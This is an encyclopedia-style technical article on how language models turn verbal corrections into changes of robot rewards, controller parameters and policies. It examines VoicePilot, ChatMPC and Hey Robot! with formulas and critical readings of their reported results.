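# Language models that turn spoken corrections into changes of robot rewards, parameters and policies

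## What a spoken correction asks a robot to change

A verbal correction is a sentence, spoken or typed, in which a person says how a robot should have behaved or should behave from now on. Since 2023, several research groups have used large language models to interpret these sentences. These models are neural networks that are trained on very large amounts of text and can also write code. The model's output changes a speed setting, a number in a formula, a few lines of code, or the next command in the robot's software.

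A robot arm carries a plate across a table and passes close to a full cup, and the person watching says "stay further from the cup". A microphone records the sentence and a speech recogniser turns it into text. Padmanabha, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2024), in *VoicePilot*, used OpenAI's recogniser Whisper for this step and placed the transcript at the end of a longer prompt that described the robot, its functions and the rules for writing code. The language model then returns output that a program can execute. For the arm, that might be one line that raises the number governing its distance from cups. The controller uses this number to compute a new motion, and the arm takes a wider path. Some systems start from typed text instead, which avoids speech recognition errors.

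### The formula behind the motion

A feature is a measured property of the robot's behaviour, such as the distance between hand and cup, the speed, or the length of the path. The whole motion from start to end is a trajectory, ξ, and Φ(ξ) is the list of its feature values, each added up over the moments of the motion. A weight is the number that sets how much one feature counts, and θ is the list of weights. A reward function turns all this into a score, often by a plain weighted sum:

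R(ξ) = θ·Φ(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula for a simulated car and a robot arm. The robot's planner searches for the trajectory with the highest score. A cost function reverses the sign, so the planner searches for the lowest value instead.

This example uses invented numbers to show what a weight does. The arm can choose among three paths, and for each one the planner adds up the distance to the cup at ten moments. Path length has a weight of −1 because longer paths waste time. The last four columns give each path's score under four weights on distance to the cup.

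| Path | Summed distance (cm) | Length (cm) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight past the cup | 200 | 60 | −20 | 0 | 20 | 140 |
| Arc around it | 300 | 95 | −35 | −5 | 25 | 205 |
| Wide detour | 450 | 200 | −110 | −65 | −20 | 250 |

When the weight on distance from the cup is 0.2, the arm takes the straight path. "Stay further from the cup" should raise the weight, but raising it to 0.3 doesn't change the motion. At 0.4 the arm switches to the arc, and at 1.0 it swings out over half the table. The weight has no unit, and nobody can tell from a value of 0.4 how many centimetres the arm will keep from the cup.

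A target value does have a unit. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, build their reward from terms that penalise the gap between a measured quantity and a desired one. In their example, a robot should raise its body to a given height. For the cup, such a term would be −w·|d − ψ|, where d is the measured distance, ψ the desired distance and w the weight. A correction can then change ψ from 10 to 20 centimetres without changing w. The weight still matters when the desired distance conflicts with something else, because it sets how far the planner will deviate from that distance.

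Many of these robots turn the formula into motion by model predictive control (MPC). The controller plans a short way ahead by minimising a cost function, carries out the first step, and plans again from where the robot now is. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes the cost as typically combining a task term, such as the distance to a goal, with terms that penalise abrupt or complicated control actions. MPC suits corrections well because a changed number takes effect in the next plan, without retraining.

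Other robots have no formula that a person could edit. They run a policy, a rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does, often in the form of a neural network. *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses two policies. The high-level policy picks a skill command, a short instruction such as "pick up the bag", and the low-level policy turns the command and the camera images into joint movements. For the arm near the cup, a useful skill command would be "move left".

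### Five places where a correction can land

The sentence about the cup can change a robot setting, a weight or target value, reward code, a skill command, or a policy's training data. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) similarly divides earlier work into corrections to cost functions, to actions and goals, to policies, and to control shared by person and robot. It adds that these systems typically treat the sentence as guidance for the task, which leaves out cases where the person is mistaken. For someone living with the robot, what the sentence changes matters mainly because it determines how long the correction lasts.

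A robot setting is a parameter that the programmer has exposed, such as speed or clearance. When a spoken correction changes a setting, the new value holds until another command or a reset overwrites it. The settings on Padmanabha and colleagues' feeding robot were speed, acceleration and scoop depth. During a seven-minute meal, the language model also received the person's earlier commands and its own earlier outputs, so it could reduce the speed further when the person said "slower" a second time.

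A changed weight or target value can remain in effect after the task ends. Miyaoka, Inoue and Nii (2023), in *ChatMPC*, make this their main argument for changing a controller's parameters. They write that a goal or a trajectory is finished with once the robot completes a run, while the controller's specification still applies in later runs and other rooms. It stays the same until another correction changes it. Physical corrections can also produce such updates. *Optimal Transport for Correctional Learning* (2023) describes a person pushing a robot arm as it carries a coffee cup. If the pushed trajectory passes further from a laptop, the weight on distance to the laptop goes up. A lasting change may not suit later tasks, since someone who wanted more room around a full cup of hot coffee may not want it around an empty one next week.

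Reward code is a short program, written by a language model, that defines the reward function. After a correction, the model writes a new version, which can add or drop terms as well as adjust numbers. The code applies while the robot works on that task. The next task gets its own program unless someone builds a way to store the old one. Miyaoka and colleagues therefore class systems that translate sentences into reward functions as short-lived in their comparison.

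Skill commands last the shortest time. In Shi and colleagues' system, the person's words temporarily replace the command that the high-level policy would have issued. The arm moves left, and once the person stops intervening, the high-level policy takes over again and behaves as it did before the correction.

The same sentence can also become training data. Shi and colleagues save it with the camera images from that moment and later fine-tune the high-level policy on these pairs. OLAF, an earlier system, converts corrections into new target actions for training. In both cases, the correction takes effect only after retraining, then stays in the network's parameters until the next round of training. It is also hard to inspect or undo, because no single parameter represents "distance from the cup".

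Newer work uses corrections to change things other than these five. A correction can change a weight only if the matching feature exists, so a robot that never measures its distance to a laptop has no weight to adjust when told "don't spill coffee on my laptop". *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) addresses this with FLEX, a method that uses a language model to edit the list of features. Given the laptop correction, FLEX adds a feature for the laptop, broadens it to electronics in general, and removes a feature about a bowl that no longer matters. The correction determines only which features count, and the weights come from demonstrations.

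In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) add a brief push to a policy's actions without changing the policy itself. The correction "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" becomes an axis, a direction, a size word and a time window. Their software can replay the push in later attempts at the same task, but a person must give a new sentence for each new task.

### What a comparative fixes and what it leaves open

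"Further", "slower" and "higher" are comparatives: with them a person asks for more or less of something relative to what the robot does now. Let ξ be the trajectory the person watched and ξ′ the next one in the same scene. "Stay further from the cup" then means

Φ_cup(ξ′) > Φ_cup(ξ),

and "slower" means the same with speed as the feature and the sign turned round. In general, a comparative picks out one feature i and a sign s, which is +1 for more and −1 for less, and requires s·[Φᵢ(ξ′) − Φᵢ(ξ)] > 0.

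A correction such as "move farther from the stove" asks only for more distance, so any increase satisfies it, from a millimetre to half a metre. A degree modifier such as "a bit" or "much" narrows the range without giving a number. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) treats such a sentence as a direction from the old trajectory to the new one. Its test counts a match whenever the sign is right, however large the change is.

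The correction also leaves the other features unspecified. An arm that tilts the plate to stay further from the cup satisfies the inequality, but the person surely expected the rest of the motion to stay roughly the same. *ExTraCT* (2024) assumes that each correction concerns a single feature, but acknowledges that a complex sentence can concern several. Even with one feature, the result depends heavily on how the programmer defined it. If the robot adds up its distances from the cup over the whole path, it can raise the total by moving further away after passing the cup, and still pass as close as before. The person almost certainly wanted more distance at the closest point.

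Where a correction lands in a weight, there is a further gap between the number and the motion. Raising the right weight can never lower its feature, provided three things hold: the scene stays the same, no other weight changes, and the planner really finds the best trajectory. The proof is short. The old trajectory was best under the old weights, so θ·Φ(ξ) ≥ θ·Φ(ξ′). The new one is best under the new weights θ′, so θ′·Φ(ξ′) ≥ θ′·Φ(ξ). The two lists of weights differ only in that θ′ᵢ is larger than θᵢ by some δ > 0. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves

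δ·[Φᵢ(ξ′) − Φᵢ(ξ)] ≥ 0.

So the feature rises or stays the same, and it stayed the same in the table when the weight went from 0.2 to 0.3. The guarantee weakens when the language model changes several weights at once, because the argument then applies only to the sum of all the changes, each multiplied by its δ. The guarantee can fail entirely if the planner returns a trajectory that is good but not optimal.

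A comparative such as "further" is also useful only when the robot is doing the right thing to the wrong degree, and does not help an arm that is reaching for the wrong bowl. Kwon and colleagues looked at how often failures were a matter of degree for two neural-network policies in simulation, on household tasks whose instructions neither policy had seen in training. They sorted 133 cases, each an instruction on which one of the policies had failed at least once. The robot reached the right target but misjudged how far or how hard to move in only 23% of the cases for one policy and 22% for the other. About half the failures came from misreading a spatial phrase such as "the middle bowl", and most of the rest from picking the wrong object. A single annotator sorted the cases, and the shares could be quite different for a robot on tasks it knows.

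### Corrections before large language models

Before large language models, researchers either wrote the mapping from words to costs by hand or trained a network to learn it. In 2016, Broad and colleagues mapped sentences to a fixed set of hand-designed planning constraints. Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, trained a network that takes the sentence as text, an overhead image and the robot's position, and produces a map with a cost for every position and a second map for speed. A model predictive control (MPC) planner adds these costs to the costs for the task, collisions and joint limits, then replans. The costs for "slower" and "stay away from the bottle" stay in the sum permanently. When the correction is an intermediate goal, such as "go to the left of the bottle", the original goal is switched off until the robot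 is close enough to the intermediate one.

In simulation, the planner alone got stuck in 6.4% of cases. One sentence of correction resolved 81% of these, and a second raised the figure to 93%. Sharma and colleagues also tested each type of sentence separately, and report success rates of 100% for speed, 95% for "stay away", 45% for "left of" and 20% for "behind". Comparatives were easier to follow, at least in the direction of the change. The training data for speed didn't specify the size of the change. Each map held one of only three values, for speeding up, slowing down or no request, so "a bit slower" and "much slower" were not distinguished.

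The network also depended on its training scenes, each of which showed two objects from a set of four. On a real arm it succeeded with 17 of 20 newly worded instructions but only 4 of 10 new kinds of object; it worked with cups and a fork but failed with a banana and a book. A year later Yu and colleagues used no such training set. Their prompt lists the reward functions that the language model may call, shows one example of the expected output and states a few rules. For everything else, the method relies on the model's general knowledge of words and code.

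## VoicePilot: a feeding robot told to move "a little faster"

A language model's general knowledge includes the meaning of "faster", but not how many degrees per second a particular arm should speed up when someone says it. Padmanabha and colleagues ran into this problem while building VoicePilot, a speech interface for Obi, a commercial robot for people who can't feed themselves. Obi has a light arm with a spoon at the end and four bowls in front of it. People normally operate it with two buttons, one to choose a bowl and one to scoop. With VoicePilot they can also say how they want the arm to move.

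### From the microphone to the spoon

A command begins with the wake phrase "Hey Obi". When the system detects the phrase, it plays a beep and records the sentence that follows. Whisper transcribes the recording, and the system sends the transcript and the prompt to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, which returns Python code. Before running the code on the robot, the software clips any speed outside the permitted range.

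The prompt has six parts:

- a description of the robot, its task and the food in each bowl, which the arm has no means of perceiving;
- three movement functions: scoop from a bowl, move to the mouth, and scrape down a bowl before scooping from it;
- notes on combining these functions, such as a four-second pause after each bite when someone wants several;
- the variables for speed, acceleration and scoop size, with their defaults and the values they can take;
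- rules for the code, which must be pure Python and must not define new functions;
- functions with which the person can start, pause or stop the robot.

Each movement function follows a fixed path, so the model never chooses joint angles. This is a sensible precaution for a spoon that approaches someone's face, but it also limits which corrections the model can carry out. The model can adjust a speed variable when the user says "faster", but it has no variable to adjust for "further from my chin". Scoop size can only be small or large, so asking for "bigger" can change it once, but asking again has no effect.

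### Adding 5 or adding 20

An earlier version of the prompt gave the speed in degrees per second, from 0 to 80, with a default of 30. When a user said "move a little faster", the model sometimes added 5 and sometimes 20, which is an increase of 17% or 67% from the default. Users often didn't notice the small increases, and overly large ones confused them.

Padmanabha and colleagues concluded that the model lacked a physical understanding of the speed variable. The prompt gave a range and a default, but didn't describe how fast 30 degrees per second looks to someone waiting for a spoon. They switched to a scale from 0 to 5 with a default of 2. The software converts the model's number back to degrees per second linearly, so the whole numbers from 0 to 5 correspond to 0, 16, 32, 48, 64 and 80 degrees per second.

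The steps become more even because the model has fewer numbers to choose from. From a speed of 30 it could choose among fifty whole-number increases, but from a speed of 2 it has only three, and "a little" fits the smallest, an increase of 1. This works without the model understanding the arm any better, as long as it keeps to whole numbers. Padmanabha and colleagues call the scale discrete, but their prompt gives only a default of 2 and a range from 0 to 5 and doesn't require whole numbers. The processing they describe clips speeds without rounding them.

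This makes speed control coarser. Nobody can ask for 40 degrees per second any more, and the smallest increase is now 16, much closer to the old 20 than to the old 5. "Faster" and "a little faster" will probably both produce one step, and "a little" would then have no effect. One step doubles the speed from 1 to 2 but adds only a quarter from 4 to 5. Two steps of "slower" take the arm from its default speed to zero.

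All this comes from an account of the design process. Between the two versions, the team had shown the robot to about 15 visitors at a disability awareness event, most of whom gave one or two commands. Padmanabha and colleagues write that the adjustments became more consistent and closer to what users expected, but they don't report how often the model added 5, how often it added 20, or how the two scales compared on the same commands. *Towards an LLM-Based Speech Interface for Robot-Assisted Feeding* (Yuan, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2024), a short companion paper, repeats the claim without figures. The improvement is plausible, but nobody measured it. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, might also have reduced the variation. Padmanabha and colleagues suggest this as a general remedy for inconsistency but don't report testing it.

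### The study with eleven older adults

The team then tested the system, with the new scale in place, on 11 residents of an independent living facility near Pittsburgh. They were 72 to 91 years old, had no disabilities, and mostly had no experience with robots. After an instructional video and a practice scoop, each person attempted five tasks by speaking, with up to three attempts per task. Success meant that the participant answered yes when asked whether the robot had adequately completed the task. The published list of commands gives these counts out of 11:

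| Task | Success at first attempt | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One scoop, quickly | 6 | 10 |
| One large scoop | 9 | 11 |
| Scrape the bowl, then one scoop | 8 | 9 |
| Three scoops from one bowl | 5 | 9 |
| One scoop from each of two bowls | 6 | 11 |

Only the quick-scoop and large-scoop tasks required a change of setting. Neither task's instruction contained a comparative, but some participants used one. Of the 20 transcribed attempts at the quick scoop, five contain "faster", eight contain "quickly" and seven contain no word about speed. Three of the five attempts with "faster" were reported as successful. Only one of the five had a degree modifier, "Feed me the yogurt a little faster", and it succeeded at once. For the large scoop, five transcripts contain "bigger" or "larger", and four of these succeeded.

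These numbers are tiny, and the measure behind them is weak. According to the transcripts, two of the six people who succeeded at first with the quick scoop had only asked for a scoop of granola. Another person, whose task was to get a large scoop, said "Feed me some blueberries slower" and reported success. Padmanabha and colleagues acknowledge that participants sometimes saw a change when the code was wrong and sometimes missed one when it was right. One participant asked for granola "faster" twice in the same words and was satisfied only the second time. The model's input still included the first request, so it may have increased the speed further, but the list of commands doesn't include the speeds needed to check this.

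The complaints fit the earlier trouble with step size. One participant said "the change in speed seemed to be not great". Six had difficulty with scoop size, mainly because the same scoop depth picks up different amounts as the bowl empties. Six also mentioned unreliable execution. Participants still liked the robot. The median rating for feeling in control was 7 out of 7, and the average score on a standard usability questionnaire was 73 out of 100. A later paper, *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), lists delay and unintended behaviour after ambiguous commands as VoicePilot's weaknesses.

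### What goes wrong before the language model

Some failures began with the transcript. Whisper turned granola into "canola" and "Renola", and Cheerios into "Cheerias" and "jureos". The language model could sometimes work around these errors, and "Phoenix or yogurt" still produced a satisfactory practice bite. Other transcripts lack their first words because the person began speaking before the beep. Losing a comparative or another word about manner is particularly risky because the command usually still makes sense without it. If the recording cuts off "quickly" in "quickly feed me some granola", the robot delivers granola at the usual speed with no sign of an error.

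In *VLAS*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured how much transcription lowered a simulated robot arm's success rate. They gave the same neural-network policy either the correct text of each instruction or a Whisper transcript of synthetic speech. With transcripts, success on the first task in a chain of five fell from 95.5% to 88.7%, and the share of chains that the robot completed fell from 58.2% to 40.2%. A policy they trained to take speech directly completed 54.6% of chains, or 51.3% with recordings of real people. That policy had the advantage of training on spoken instructions from the same benchmark, while Whisper is a general-purpose recogniser.

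The harm a speech recognition error does depends on which word it changes. Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, studied language models that turn requests into function calls, which is close to what VoicePilot does. The models made the right decision 82.3% of the time with correct text, but 71.9% to 74.9% of the time with transcripts from three speech recognisers, even though these got only 6% to 8% of the words wrong. When the team altered one word at a time, accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points for a minor word such as "the", 21.9 for a number and 25.7 for a negation. They didn't test comparatives separately, but a comparative also carries a direction in a single word, and if "slower" becomes "lower" the robot will adjust the wrong quantity.

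Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, describe a smart-home command, "Heat down", that Whisper transcribed as "Feet down" when there were other voices in the background, much as in a dining room. The language model responded with an instruction to deactivate the feet. The larger of their two systems that combined Whisper with a language model interpreted 98.3% of commands correctly in clean recordings, but 60.2% when the background voices were as loud as the speaker.

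Other evidence is more encouraging. In *From Woofs to Words* (2026), a dialogue system for a robot guide dog lost only 5.2% accuracy when the experimenters altered each character of the user's replies with a probability of 30%. But random edits mostly produce misspellings, which a language model can often decode. Both words in "feet down" are spelled correctly, so nothing in the phrase shows that it is wrong. The speech module in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) reached 97.9% accuracy with a robot arm and erred only on longer instructions, but the test included just three speakers and 30 commands.

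Speech recognition may be considerably worse for Obi's intended users than for the eleven residents. *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (2026) cites earlier findings that dysarthria, which makes speech slurred or slow, affects up to 78% of children with cerebral palsy and can reduce recognition accuracy to 50–60%.

### Pauses and delays

The software also has to decide when the person has finished. Many systems wait for a fixed length of silence, and a short wait cuts people off when they hesitate. If someone says "a bit slower", thinks for a moment and adds "and a smaller scoop", the system may miss the second request. Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?*, calculated the trade-off between delay and interruption from Turkish video calls. A system with a fixed limit must wait 1.38 seconds every time someone finishes in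 order to interrupt no more than 10% of the pauses within a speaker's turn. Adding a model that judges from the words whether the turn is over shortened the wait by only about a tenth of a second.

*Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* (Skantze and Irfan, 2025) combined a model of this kind with one that analyses the sound of the voice. The robot could tolerate pauses of up to three seconds and still reply after half a second in favourable cases, partly because it prepared answers while the person was talking. The 39 adults who tried it preferred it to the usual fixed wait. A simpler solution is an end word, as in *Architecting Large Action Models*, where the robot arm passes a command on only once the speaker says "execute". Pauses then don't matter, but every correction is one word longer.

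Transcription and code generation then add their own delay. In VoicePilot it was a few seconds, and early users who couldn't tell whether the system had heard them sometimes repeated the command. Repeating "give me yogurt" is mostly a nuisance, but a repeated "faster" can count as a second correction and raise the speed twice. The team therefore added spoken messages, including "Got it, processing" after each command. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) supports this choice with its finding that short spoken fillers made delays of 4 and 6.5 seconds seem more acceptable to people talking with virtual characters.

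A filler doesn't help when the arm is already moving. At VoicePilot's default speed, a joint can turn 64 degrees in two seconds. Even to stop the arm, the person has to say the wake phrase and wait for Whisper and GPT-3.5 Turbo to process the command, because the language model calls the stop function. *Architecting Large Action Models* describes a safer design in which the speech module itself reacts to the word "STOP" and blocks further movement until the person says "OKAY".

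## ChatMPC and Hey Robot!: changing the cost function of a moving robot

Unlike Obi's arm, a wheeled robot under model predictive control (MPC) has no fixed path, and a correction can change its route by changing the numbers used to plan it. ChatMPC and Hey Robot! both take these corrections as typed sentences. ChatMPC can only double or halve one number at a time, while Hey Robot! lets a language model write a whole new cost function.

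### ChatMPC: doubling and halving

Miyaoka and colleagues simulated a cleaning robot that had to reach a goal without running into vases or toys. The robot plans every 0.2 seconds. When the user types a sentence, a second, slower loop changes the planner's parameters.

The language model in this loop, Sentence-BERT, doesn't write text. It turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A classifier then assigns the list to one of four classes: more care around vases, less care around vases, and the same two for toys. The team wrote five example sentences for each class, such as "Too close to the vase." Each class comes with a marker s for each parameter θ, and the update rule is

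θ_new = d^s · θ_old, with d = 2.

A marker of +1 doubles the parameter, −1 halves it and 0 leaves it unchanged. The team mentions adding a fixed amount as an alternative but doesn't test it. Multiplication keeps the parameter positive and lets opposite corrections cancel exactly.

In principle θ can sit in the cost function. In the experiment the cost function never changes, and the corrections act on a constraint, a condition that every plan must satisfy. Let D be the robot's distance from an obstacle and R = 0.5 a safety margin around it, and let h = D² − R². Then h is zero at the edge of the margin and positive outside it. From one step to the next, the plan must satisfy

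h_next ≥ (1 − γ)·h_now.

So γ is the largest share of h that the robot may use up in one step. Vases and toys each have their own γ, and both start at 0.4. For a robot at distance 2 from a vase, h is 3.75, and the constraint works out as follows:

| γ | Smallest h allowed after one step | Closest distance allowed after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 2.25 | 1.58 |
| 0.2 | 3.00 | 1.80 |

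The command "Separate from the vase" halves the vase's γ to 0.2, so the robot must approach vases more slowly. Because the planner looks eight steps ahead, it often chooses a wider route. The lower γ therefore usually gives the person the distance they asked for. But no value of γ changes the minimum distance, so a slow robot may still creep up to the margin.

The user can't change the margin, the limits on acceleration or any part of the cost function. If the robot starts outside the margin and γ is at most 1, h can never become negative, so the robot stays outside. Miyaoka and colleagues only require γ to be positive, which doesn't guarantee this. Saying "You don't have to be so careful about the toy" once raises γ from 0.4 to 0.8, and saying it again raises it to 1.6. The constraint then becomes h_next ≥ −0.6·h_now, which allows the robot to drive into the margin. Capping γ at 1 would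 prevent this, but the update rule has no cap.

The experiment did not reach that point. The robot crossed each of two differently furnished rooms three times, first without a correction, then after "Separate from the vase", and then after the sentence about the toy. In both rooms the plotted path moved away from the vases and then closer to the toys. This supports the team's claim that a change to the controller carries over to other places, but the evidence comes from only two rooms and includes no measured distances.

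This is a very weak test of language understanding. The two sentences nearly repeat the training examples "Please separate from the vase" and "You do not need to be careful about the toy", and the team doesn't report the classifier's accuracy. None of the four classes means "change nothing", so even an unrelated question, such as one about the battery, would change how the robot behaves towards a vase or a toy.

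The size of the change does not depend on the wording. "A bit further" and "much further" both halve γ, which can only take values such as 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, so a person who would be happiest with 0.3 can alternate between 0.2 and 0.4 forever. The 2023 paper left open whether the exchange between user and robot converges. *Chat-Driven Reconfiguration of Model Predictive Control* (Miyaoka, Inoue and Maestre, 2025) addresses this with convergence guarantees, and adds a mode in which the user describes the robot's surroundings to complement its sensors.

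*INSTRUCTMPC* (Wu, Ai and Li, 2025) uses language to forecast disturbances and leaves the cost weights unchanged. A language model reads a text about, say, the wind or an approaching deadline, estimates how likely each of several preset scenarios is, and gives the MPC a weighted average of the disturbances they would bring. After the real disturbances have occurred, further training adjusts the language model.

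### Hey Robot!: four assistants

In *Hey Robot! Personalizing Robot Navigation through Model Predictive Control*, Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues (2024) give the language model far more freedom. Their wheeled robot drives among pedestrians, and GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, reads the user's requests. The model has four roles, which the team calls assistants, each with its own prompt.

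Suppose the robot is following a path. Its cost function is then

J = w_c·J_c + w_l·J_l + w_v·(v − v_ref)² + w_a·a² + w_ω·ω².

The first two terms measure how far the robot is from where it should be, sideways and along the path. The third penalises the difference between the robot's speed v and a reference speed v_ref. The last two penalise acceleration and turning, so higher weights on them should make the motion smoother.

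The capability assistant receives each request along with the code of this cost function and determines whether the existing terms can satisfy it. They can satisfy "Be faster", because the function already has a speed term, but "Follow the closest human" needs a new term, so that request goes to the cost generation assistant.

The second assistant writes a new cost function as code. It can pick ready-made terms from a list or write its own, but it must always include terms for speed, acceleration and turning. Its prompt also specifies squaring a quantity to minimise it and using its inverse to maximise it. To make the robot follow a person, the assistant adds the squared distance between the robot and the nearest person. It can also create new target values, such as a safe distance, which later corrections can change without new code.

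The weight retrieval assistant then sets the weights and target values. If the user asks the robot to adapt to its surroundings, a camera assistant first turns a photo into a short list of advice about driving there, which the weight retrieval assistant then uses.

Updating the weights and target values took about 3 seconds, and producing a new cost function took about 7. In the team's main simulation the robot drove at about 2.5 metres per second, so it would cover about 7 metres before "be faster" took effect and about 17 before it started on a new task. Until then, it continues to follow the old cost function.

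### Ratings in place of weights

Language models handle numerical tasks badly, so Martinez-Baselga and colleagues don't ask for weights. The model rates the importance of each term with a whole number z from 0 to 10, and the software divides each rating by the mean of all of them:

w_i = z_i / z̄.

The idea resembles VoicePilot's coarse speed scale. But the model sets target values directly, because in the team's experience it gives reasonable values for quantities with a physical meaning. Padmanabha and colleagues had the opposite experience with degrees per second. Perhaps training data contain more about driving speeds than about the joint speeds of feeding robots, but neither team measured this.

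To change the robot's speed, the model has to change the target value, v_ref. Raising w_v alone keeps the robot closer to its present speed.

The ratings have a weakness, which showed up when the team asked the robot to "be smoother". In two of ten tries the model raised the ratings for acceleration and turning but raised the path ratings by more. The following numbers are invented, but they show what happens:

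| Term | Old rating | Old weight | New rating | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path, sideways | 5 | 1.00 | 9 | 1.22 |
| Path, along | 5 | 1.00 | 9 | 1.22 |
| Speed | 5 | 1.00 | 5 | 0.68 |
| Acceleration | 5 | 1.00 | 7 | 0.95 |
| Turning | 5 | 1.00 | 7 | 0.95 |

The mean rating rises from 5 to 7.4, so a rating of 7 now gives a weight of 0.95. The smoothness weights fall, although the model's changes were meant to increase smoothness.

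The division doesn't affect how the robot drives, because scaling all the weights by the same number doesn't change which plan has the lowest cost. Weights of 9, 9, 5, 7 and 7 would produce the same driving. Only the ratios between the weights matter. The ratio of the smoothness weight to the path weight has fallen from 1 to 0.78, while its ratio to the speed weight has risen from 1 to 1.4. The robot will probably turn more sharply to stay on its path, but it may brake and accelerate more gently because holding the reference speed now counts for less. Whether a passenger would call this smoother depends on how winding the path is.

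The same effect appears in real ratings from the camera test, which also started with every rating at 5. For a picture of a confined space without people, the model raised the speed rating to 6, but the mean rating rose to 7, so the weight on speed fell to 0.86. The paper describes path and speed as the most important terms for this picture, although the model rated turning at 7, higher than speed.

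A simple remedy would be to let the model change only the ratings that the request concerns. If acceleration and turning go to 7 and the rest stay at 5, the smoothness weights become 1.21 and the others 0.86. Both smoothness weights have then grown by the same factor relative to the others, so the first section's proof for a single weight also applies to the sum of the two smoothness costs. That sum can't go up as long as the planner finds the best plan. However, a term already rated 10 can gain weight only if other ratings are lowered.

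### Sixty tuning requests

The team tested the weight retrieval assistant with six requests, ten times each. They counted a try as right if the weights and target values changed in line with the request:

| Request | Expected change | Right out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Be faster | Higher reference speed | 10 |
| Take more distance to humans | Larger safe distance | 10 |
| Stick to the path | Higher weights on the path terms | 10 |
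| Be smoother | Higher weights on acceleration and turning | 8 |
| Increase rotation capabilities | Lower weight on turning | 10 |
| You can rotate more | Lower weight on turning | 10 |

The total is 58 of 60, which is high for a small model without any training for the task. But the test used only six sentences, two of which ask for the same thing, and repeating them mainly tests whether the model is consistent. The test did not measure whether the robot then moved as requested, or how much any number changed. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues suggest repeating a failed request or making it more specific, but the user must first notice that "be smoother" had no effect, and VoicePilot's users often missed small changes.

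The second row of the table also raises a question about the cost function behind it. According to the printed formula, the safe-distance term is

(D² − d_safe)², applied only when D² is larger than d_safe,

where D is the distance to the nearest person. A robot that minimises this term moves towards people who are far away and ignores those who are too close. Raising the term's weight, which the team lists as a desirable response to "take more distance", would strengthen the pull. The formula also compares a squared distance with a plain one. This could well be a slip in the paper and not in the robot's code, but both the preprint and the conference version print it this way. A test that only looks at whether d_safe went up can't tell the difference.

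The cost generation assistant, tested on its own set of six requests, also got 58 of 60 right. In one error, the model was asked to maximise the distance to the closest human but wrote a term that minimised it. The team guesses that the request is too unusual. In the other error, the model wrote the safe distance into the code as a fixed number, so a later request to stay "further away" would have had no target value to change. The capability assistant failed only twice, both times by requesting a new cost function that the robot didn't need, which only adds a few seconds' delay.

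### From the request to the motion

A separate simulation shows how the robot drove. It followed a path down the middle of a corridor with pedestrians, ten times without any further instruction and ten times with each of five additions. The user gave these together with the task, so they are instructions about manner, and none of them corrects a motion that the user had just watched. The table gives the means:

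| Added to "Follow the reference path" | Speed (m/s) | Turning rate (rad/s) | Minimum distance to pedestrians (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.49 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Drive quickly | 2.56 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Drive carefully | 1.38 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| In a factory without humans | 2.55 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| In a hospital | 1.41 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Keep at least 1.5 m from pedestrians | 1.74 | 0.16 | 1.16 |

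"Drive quickly" raised the mean speed by 3%. The speed varied more than that between runs with the same instruction, so the difference could be due to chance. The robot may already have been close to its top speed, but the paper doesn't give the reference speeds the model set. "Drive carefully" cut the speed by 45%.

It also brought the robot closer to people. The minimum distance fell from 0.22 to 0.15 metres, which is unlikely to be chance given a standard deviation of 0.04 in both cases. The path-following cost function may explain this, because none of its terms concerns people. If the assistants kept this function, the model could make the robot more careful only by changing its speed and smoothness. A robot that avoids sharp turns swerves less around pedestrians, and the path did get shorter, from 35.0 to 33.3 metres. Most people who ask a robot to be careful would surely expect it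 to leave at least as much room as before. The robot kept more than twice as much distance from pedestrians when told it was in a factory without humans as when told to be careful.

Only the request for 1.5 metres named a distance, and it had by far the largest effect on distance. The result was 1.16 metres, still short of the 1.5 metres requested as a minimum, probably because distance was only one of several terms in the cost function. The way distance was measured may also explain part of the shortfall. The cost terms in the paper use the distance between centres, but the table presumably gives the distance between edges, since a robot can't pass 0.15 metres from a pedestrian, centre to centre, without a collision. The duration of runs with this request also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 5.6 seconds, compared with about 1 second for the others.

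In a further test with ten runs, the robot's paths differed. The team attributes this to the weights and target values, which varied from run to run because the request did not specify them. So the same sentence can produce changes of different sizes, even when the direction is right.

The team also drove a real Turtlebot 2 robot among four people in a laboratory while a user kept changing the instructions. They report that it responded well but give no measurements. In the conference version, Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues (2025) add that requests about things the robot can't observe may cause erratic behaviour. They leave tests with non-expert users for later.

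### Constraints that a correction can't change

The simulated robot had no collisions in any of the 60 corridor runs. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues credit the collision constraints, which the language model can't edit. For every pedestrian and every step of the plan, the robot's planned position p and the pedestrian's predicted position o must satisfy

‖p − o‖ ≥ r,

where r is the robot's radius plus the pedestrian's. A similar constraint covers walls and other fixed obstacles.

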